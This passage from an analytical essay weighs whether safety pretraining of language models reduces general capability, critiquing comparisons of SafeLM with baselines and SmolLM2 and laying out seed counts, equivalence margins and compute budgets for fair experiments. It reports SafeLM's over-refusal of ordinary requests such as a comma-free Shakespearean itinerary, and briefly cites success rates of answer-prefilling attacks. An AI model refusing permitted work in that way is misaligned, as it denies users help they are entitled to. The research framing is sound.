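The model may have lost only the information that the filter deleted, with no damage to the rest of its knowledge. One of the three kinds of harmless question asks about side effects, which is exactly what the filter removed. If the three kinds were equally common and the baseline did equally well on each, getting every side-effect question wrong would lower the score by 73.46 / 3 = 24.5 points, and the observed drop was 19.6. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the filter left the model with too little data to answer safe questions well. Separate scores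 for the three kinds of question would settle this.

Either way, the loss affects a user who asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. Fine-tuning could teach the model how to answer such a question, but it could teach the answer itself only if the fine-tuning data contained it.

The less drastic methods had the opposite problem of leaving the model open to attack. When the filter removed only the harmful reverse statements, an attacker who supplied the start of an answer still succeeded in 30.6% of cases, because the model could work backwards from the warnings. Rewriting the harmful statements left the rate at 43.0%. Adding safety labels to the lightly filtered text brought it down to 7.6%. Accuracy on harmless questions was then 75.00%, slightly above the baseline's, but a single pair of scores can't show that the labels improved it. In this small world, a developer could keep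 the warnings and still have a fairly safe model.

### Two outside tests of SafeLM

In Li and colleagues' table, SafeLM scores 4.2 points higher than an ordinary model on the multiple-choice tests. They point out that this is probably because SafeLM was trained on about six times as many tokens as their own models.

They attribute SafeLM's low IFEval score to severe over-refusal. For example, it declined to write a trip itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas and a diaper advertisement in a particular data format. Such refusals probably explain part of the drop. But to halve the score on their own, they would have to affect about half of the prompts that SafeLM could otherwise have handled, and the judge marked only about 11% of its answers to everyday requests as unhelpful. SafeLM was also trained on different instruction data from the other two models, which could easily affect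 how well it follows detailed instructions.

In the second outside test, *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about capability. They compare the same instruction-tuned SafeLM with SmolLM2, the model whose training recipe it followed, after giving SmolLM2 the same safety post-training. SafeLM averages 27.4% on four benchmarks and SmolLM2 averages 48.0%. Shang and colleagues call SmolLM2 SafeLM's standard-pretrained counterpart and infer that safety pretraining may weaken general capability.

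The finished SmolLM2, though, was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, while SafeLM was trained on 600 billion. The raw-data baseline from Maini and colleagues is a much better comparison because it had the same training length as SafeLM. The table lists the baseline's scores beside those from Shang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | SafeLM (Shang and colleagues) | Raw-data baseline (Maini and colleagues) | SmolLM2 (Shang and colleagues) |
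|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.6% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 21.1% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| GSM8K | 5.3% | 7.0% | 31.8% |
| WinoGrande | 56.7% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| **Average** | **27.4%** | **27.7%** | **48.0%** |

SafeLM's score differs by only 0.3 points from that of the baseline model, which was trained without any safety intervention. This difference means little, because the two teams may have tested their models differently and the baseline had probably not been instruction-tuned. But nearly all of the 20.6-point gap between SafeLM and SmolLM2 can be explained without safety pretraining.

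It is also unclear which version of SmolLM2 Shang and colleagues started from. Most of the paper describes it as the pretrained model, but an appendix table names the version its developers had already instruction-tuned. Its GSM8K score of 31.8% is close to the 31.1% that the developers report for the pretrained model, which suggests that Shang and colleagues used that one.

The choice of benchmarks also makes SafeLM look worse than it would on a broader set. Maini and colleagues' models scored close to the floor on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and SafeLM still does after instruction tuning. If letter scoring caused the low scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, tuning on general conversations did not fix the problem. Fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA's own training questions would be a better test of whether SafeLM lacks the knowledge or is only unfamiliar with the format.

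Shang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on GSM8K for one epoch to find out whether safety survives further training. Harmful compliance, averaged over four sets of harmful requests, rose from 2.6% to 14.2% for SmolLM2 but only from 0.2% to 0.8% for SafeLM. But they measured general capability before this fine-tuning. With GSM8K scores from afterward, they could have compared the two models' arithmetic after identical preparation.

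### Which comparisons are fair?

SafeLM's apparent capability depends mainly on how long the other model trained.

| Source | Tokens, SafeLM | Tokens, other model | SafeLM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 600 billion | 100 billion | +4.2 points on six tests |
| Maini and colleagues | 600 billion | 600 billion | +0.1 points on nine tests |
| Shang and colleagues | 600 billion | about 11 trillion | −20.6 points on four tests |

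Only the middle row gives much evidence about the effect of safety pretraining, because those two models shared a base corpus and a training length. Li and colleagues' comparison of models with and without labels is fair for the same reason, as are Korbak and colleagues' comparisons between training methods. The other two rows are of practical use to a developer choosing between two released models, who cares how well each performs, whatever the cause. SmolLM2 is clearly the more capable on these four tests.

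Fine-tuning both models before testing would remove SmolLM2's advantage in handling the test format, but the comparison would still be unfair because SmolLM2 would keep what it learned from 18 times as much text. Zhang and colleagues found that a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, compared with 70% before, and that this factor rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The models therefore need equal amounts of pretraining computation if the comparison is to isolate the effect of a safety intervention.

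Shang and colleagues make one comparison that avoids the problem. They trained a copy of SmolLM2 to imitate SafeLM's word choices on safety-related prompts while continuing its ordinary instruction tuning. This copy averaged 48.2% on the four capability tests, compared with 48.0% for the copy with safety post-training alone, and its harmful compliance after the GSM8K fine-tuning was 5.2% instead of 14.2%. It scored 1.1 points lower than the other copy on both MMLU and GSM8K, but 1.8 higher on CommonsenseQA and 1.2 higher on WinoGrande. A model can evidently learn much of SafeLM's behaviour with little or no loss in these test scores. But this copy learned it after pretraining, when safety text could not displace other text in the corpus.

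## What experiment would justify a claim of no cost, or of a gain?

To measure how much capability is lost when safety text displaces other text in the corpus, researchers have to pretrain models both with and without the safety text, several times each. Most other improvements to the published comparisons need far fewer resources, but researchers have to plan many of them before training starts.

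### Decisions to make before training

Researchers should first write down the claim they want to test and its equivalence margin. For example, results could contradict the claim that "the safer model loses no more than one point on the average of these eight benchmarks." Vaguer wording is common. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which adds safety data between pretraining and instruction tuning, describes general capability as preserved. It also describes capability as "competitive" with two other methods that add safety data early, which could be true even if all three methods reduce capability.

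A margin in points means little to a developer on its own, so it helps to use the baseline's learning curve to convert it into an amount of training. If the baseline gained 0.4 points over the last tenth of its training, a loss of 0.4 points is equivalent to losing very roughly a tenth of the training. The conversion is crude because developers often lower the learning rate or change the data near the end of training, and either can speed up the gains.

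Next, the researchers should fix the benchmarks, prompts, answer formats and weights. A pilot can show which tasks the baseline performs at chance level on, so that they can drop those tasks or score them differently. The pilot should use only baseline models, because researchers who chose tasks after seeing the safer model's scores could easily favour the ones it did well on. A released model of similar size and training length would be enough. For a 1.7-billion-parameter study, testing Maini and colleagues' raw-data checkpoint would already show that CommonsenseQA needs another format.

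The final set should include factual recall, written answers, the loss on held-out text (how badly the model predicts documents it hasn't seen), and the subjects closest to whatever the intervention removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report several of these separately in *DETER*. They removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the rest. For some models, they also interrupted training every 50 steps to push the model away from predicting medical text. At the largest size, filtering alone raised the loss by only 0.03 on general exam questions but by 0.44 on biology questions, measured on their scale. An average over all subjects would have hidden most of the damage to biology.

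These tests must use the exact configuration whose safety the paper reports, including SafeBeam if the safety result depends on it.

Researchers also need to decide what to keep equal during training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) insert short first-person comments into web documents, using a language model to write the comments according to a list of values. For comparison, they also train a filtered model, but they leave the harmful documents in its training batches and switch off learning on them. This avoids the problem of changed document order, because every other document appears at the same point in training as in the baseline. But the filtered model learns from about 5.5% fewer tokens, whereas a developer would normally replace the missing text.

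Identical training settings can also favour one corpus. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on the web corpus DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At one common learning rate, DCLM gave better results on text prediction and five benchmarks, but at a slightly higher rate the stricter version did. A learning rate tuned for the unfiltered corpus could therefore make a filter look harmful, and one tuned for the filtered corpus could make it look beneficial. Wang and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each corpus before comparing them, as a developer would. A safety study could try a few learning rates for each condition on a small model and fix the choice before the main runs.

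Finally, the paper should report the score on every task for every run, including tasks the researchers dropped from the average. Publishing the models' individual answers would let others compare two models question by question.

### The number of runs and their cost

If researchers train n models in each condition and the scores have a seed deviation of s, the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages is

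± 1.96 × s × √(2 / n)

For s = 1 point and an interval of ±1 point, n must be at least 2 × 1.96² = 7.7. Each condition therefore needs eight runs if the researchers already know s, or nine if they estimate it from the same runs.

Training eight models with 6.9 billion parameters in each of two conditions would take 16 × 20,000 = 320,000 H100 hours, at Tice and colleagues' 20,000 hours per run. That is a lot of compute for an academic group, but *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study of pretraining data, used about 820,000 H100 hours to train 1,050 smaller models.

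Even eight runs per condition may be too few to support a claim that safety pretraining doesn't reduce capability. With a margin of 1 point and s = 1, the 90% interval used in equivalence testing extends 0.82 points either side of the observed difference. To pass the test, that difference would have to be smaller than 0.18 points, and two equally good recipes would produce a difference that small only about 28% of the time. The table gives the number of runs per condition needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero and the margin is 1 point.

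| Seed deviation of the average | Runs for an interval of ±1 point | Runs for non-inferiority | Runs for equivalence | H100 hours for equivalence, two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 13 | 18 | 720,000 |
| 0.5 points | 2 | 4 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 0.25 points | 1 | 1 | 2 | 80,000 |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the seed deviation, so using benchmarks whose scores vary less between seeds can save more computation than almost any other change to the design. The smallest numbers of runs in the table are too low, because researchers can't check the seed deviation with one or two runs. Three or four runs per condition would be a sensible minimum, even for a very steady average.

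Individual benchmarks are noisier than averages. In models with 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations across seeds of up to 2 points on most tasks for some corpora. With a deviation of 2 points, an interval of ±1 point would take 31 runs per condition. Researchers should therefore apply the narrow margin to the average, and perhaps a wider one to a few important groups of tasks, such as factual recall. They can report the other tasks with intervals, without claiming that each is unchanged.

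### What recent studies repeat

Recent studies of pretraining interventions usually repeat only the stages of training that take less compute. Glarou and Jaggi average their main results over three fine-tuning seeds, but they pretrained each model with a single seed, which they list as a limitation. Minder and colleagues also caution that their results come from a single seed.

*DETER* doesn't set a margin in advance either. Glarou and Jaggi describe the loss of retained ability as limited, and support this with losses measured against an unfiltered model. But they also adjusted their methods to keep that loss small. At the largest size, they weakened the suppression and chose a different filtering rate for a rival method so that general performance stayed comparable across sizes. This is a reasonable way to compare two methods at an equal loss of general performance, but it makes the small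 loss weaker evidence that the method preserves general ability, because the researchers partly chose the size of the loss. A new pair of runs, with the suppression strength fixed beforehand, would be a fairer test.

### Cheaper substitutes

**Paired questions** cost nothing extra, but they reduce only the item sampling error and leave the seed variance untouched.

**Averaging checkpoints** also takes little extra compute, because researchers normally save several copies of a model near the end of training. Heineman and colleagues found that ARC-Challenge scores varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. Averaging removes much of this variation, but it can't remove differences between runs that come from the initial parameters and data order, which all checkpoints in a run share. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, with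 0.8 points from the run as a whole and 0.6 points from the choice of final checkpoint (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Averaging could at best reduce the deviation to 0.8 points, which would lower the number of runs required from eight to five.

Late checkpoints from a single pilot run can also suggest which benchmarks are too noisy to include. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial parameters and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between these runs (R² = 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

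**Interventions late in training** save much more compute. All the models can branch from one pretrained checkpoint, so researchers run most of the pretraining only once. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, midtraining covers about 9% of the tokens, which would take roughly 1,800 of the 20,000 hours. Sixteen branches would take about 29,000 hours before post-training, less than a tenth of the time needed for sixteen complete runs.

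However, the branches share whatever was unusual about that checkpoint. Eight branches per condition could show precisely how safety text affects one pretrained model, but the effect might differ in another pretraining run. The branches also can't show the effect of an intervention that starts at the beginning of pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a late test would have overstated how much adding the documents throughout lowered MMLU scores, and understated how much it lowered ARC-Easy scores.

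**Smaller models** are the only substitute here that lets researchers repeat all of pretraining with little compute. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 530 hours, and sixteen such runs need about 8,400. The results may not apply to larger models.

### Do small models predict the results of larger ones?

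Magnusson and colleagues ran the most direct test, for pretraining data in general, of whether comparisons between small models hold for larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of the 25 corpora that Heineman and colleagues later reused. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the corpus that gave the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. Training the smaller models took roughly 2% as much computation.

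The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so the small models picked the wrong corpus in about 60 of them. The mistakes are probably concentrated among pairs with similar scores, and most safety comparisons are between such pairs. Picking the better corpus is also easier than predicting the size of the gap, which a developer needs to know to tell whether the loss is under one point.

Very small models were enough to predict how corpora would rank on ARC-Easy, but rankings on BoolQ were hardly predictable at all. Scoring the probability of the correct answer raised the success rate above 80% for several benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests, with only 0.01% of the computation. It didn't help with two mathematics benchmarks when the aim was to predict the larger models' accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods of fitting a trend through several model sizes, and none did better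 than relying on a single size for the same computation.

The 25 corpora differ in their sources, deduplication methods and strictness of quality filtering, but none tests a safety intervention. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about refusal dialogues, warning tags or rewritten harmful passages. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for better ways to rank corpora with small models, but it uses the same 25 corpora and the same target size, so it doesn't test safety interventions either.

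Wang and colleagues tested 23 other recipes, also without safety data, and tuned each large model's training to its corpus. They compared how the corpora ranked on small and large models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at ordinary learning rates, and above 0.92 when those rates were tens to hundreds of times lower.

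Training models at a tiny learning rate is useful for choosing between corpora, but less useful for measuring a capability cost. A model trained this way learns much less from the same text, so the gap between two such models may be a poor estimate of the gap a developer would see.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the small models can be too small. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix data sources, reports that the rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models fell to about 0.73 when the small models had only 1 million parameters, and concludes that models this small are unreliable for choosing a mixture. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny experiments tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code because the models are trained too little.

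*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that the better number of repetitions can change with model size. On text derived from Wikipedia, models with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, while models with 80 million, little more than twice the size, did better with 24. A similar reversal could affect filtering studies, since researchers often repeat the surviving documents to restore the length of the corpus. A safety filter usually causes far less repetition than this, so the effect would probably be much smaller.

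Minder and colleagues provide rare evidence of how a safety intervention's effects change with scale. They ran the same comparison on models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and on models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Models that received the value-based comments late in training showed a small drop in capability at the larger scale but not at the smaller one. Minder and colleagues suggest that the drop may be random variation, or that the model represented the desired character using some capacity that would otherwise have stored facts. With only one run per condition, we can't tell these explanations apart. Adding the comments from the start reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas more than adding them late did, by about 4 points at the smaller scale and 19 points at the larger one.

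A practical compromise would be to run eight small models per condition, then a single pair at 6.9 billion parameters. By the estimates above, this would take about 48,000 hours instead of 320,000. The small models could detect modest losses, and the large pair could reveal a big loss that appears only in larger models. But if the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, the interval for the large pair would extend about 2.8 points either side of the measured difference, so it couldn't establish that a large model loses less than one point. Training small models at two or three sizes would at least show whether the gap grows with size.

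### The extra control for a claimed gain

To claim that safety pretraining improves capability, researchers need another experimental condition that separates the effect of the safety content from the effect of rewriting. Comparing raw text with safe rewrites combines the two. Sam and colleagues, for example, attribute their apparent gain to the quality of the synthetic text.

The control is a model trained on an equal amount of rewritten text without the safety content. This text should be written by the same language model as the safety text, in the same formats, and should replace the same amount of web text. The table uses invented scores to show how the result might look.

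| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 43.0% |
| With neutral rewrites | 44.0% |
| With safety rewrites | 43.7% |

The model trained on safety rewrites scores 0.7 points higher than the original. But rewriting without safety content added 1.0 point, so the safety content lowered the score by 0.3 points. Estimating that drop to within 0.3 points would take six runs per condition, even if the standard deviation across seeds were only 0.25 points. With eight runs per condition at 6.9 billion parameters, adding the rewriting-only control would raise the compute time from 320,000 to 480,000 hours.

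Researchers could produce neutral rewrites from harmless passages, but then the two models would also learn about different subjects. Or they could rewrite the same harmful passages faithfully, without the warnings and moral commentary. This keeps the subject constant, but the resulting model would be less safe, and the researchers might not want to release it. Refusal dialogues need their own control, such as ordinary questions with helpful answers of the same length. Otherwise a gain might come from practice at answering questions.

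Few studies come close to this design. In smaller experiments on models with 1.7 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues replaced their value-based comments with summaries of the documents. The models trained with summaries followed the list of values little better than a model trained with no comments, which suggests that the values in the original comments mattered. This was a control for the safety result, but running a full set of capability tests on the same models would also show whether the value-based comments affect capability differently from other added text.

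In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) compare safety text with other training text, including synthetic text without safety content. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model, already trained on 49 billion tokens, on 500 million tokens from one of six sources. These included ordinary web text, mathematical web text, synthetic educational text, and safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques. After identical instruction tuning, the model trained on safety text averaged about 0.9 points lower on four multiple-choice benchmarks than the model trained on ordinary web text.

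That 0.9-point gap still combines the effect of the safety content with the effects of all other differences between the safety text and web pages. A comparison with the synthetic educational text would better isolate the effect of the safety content, but not completely. The two texts come from different sources, and Lu and colleagues had to repeat the safety text 2.3 times to fill the 500 million tokens, while they had more than enough educational text. Their three seeds also cover only the later tuning and evaluation, so chance variation in continued pretraining could account for some of the gap.

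Tice and colleagues' bad-conduct documents partly control for the moral content of the good-conduct ones, but both sets describe AI systems facing difficult choices. Training on a third set of synthetic articles about unrelated subjects would show whether any added synthetic text has this effect.

The right baseline also depends on what data the developer would otherwise train on. In the invented example, switching to safety rewrites would gain 0.7 points for a developer who trains on unaltered web text, but lose 0.3 for one who already rewrites part of the corpus to make training more efficient.
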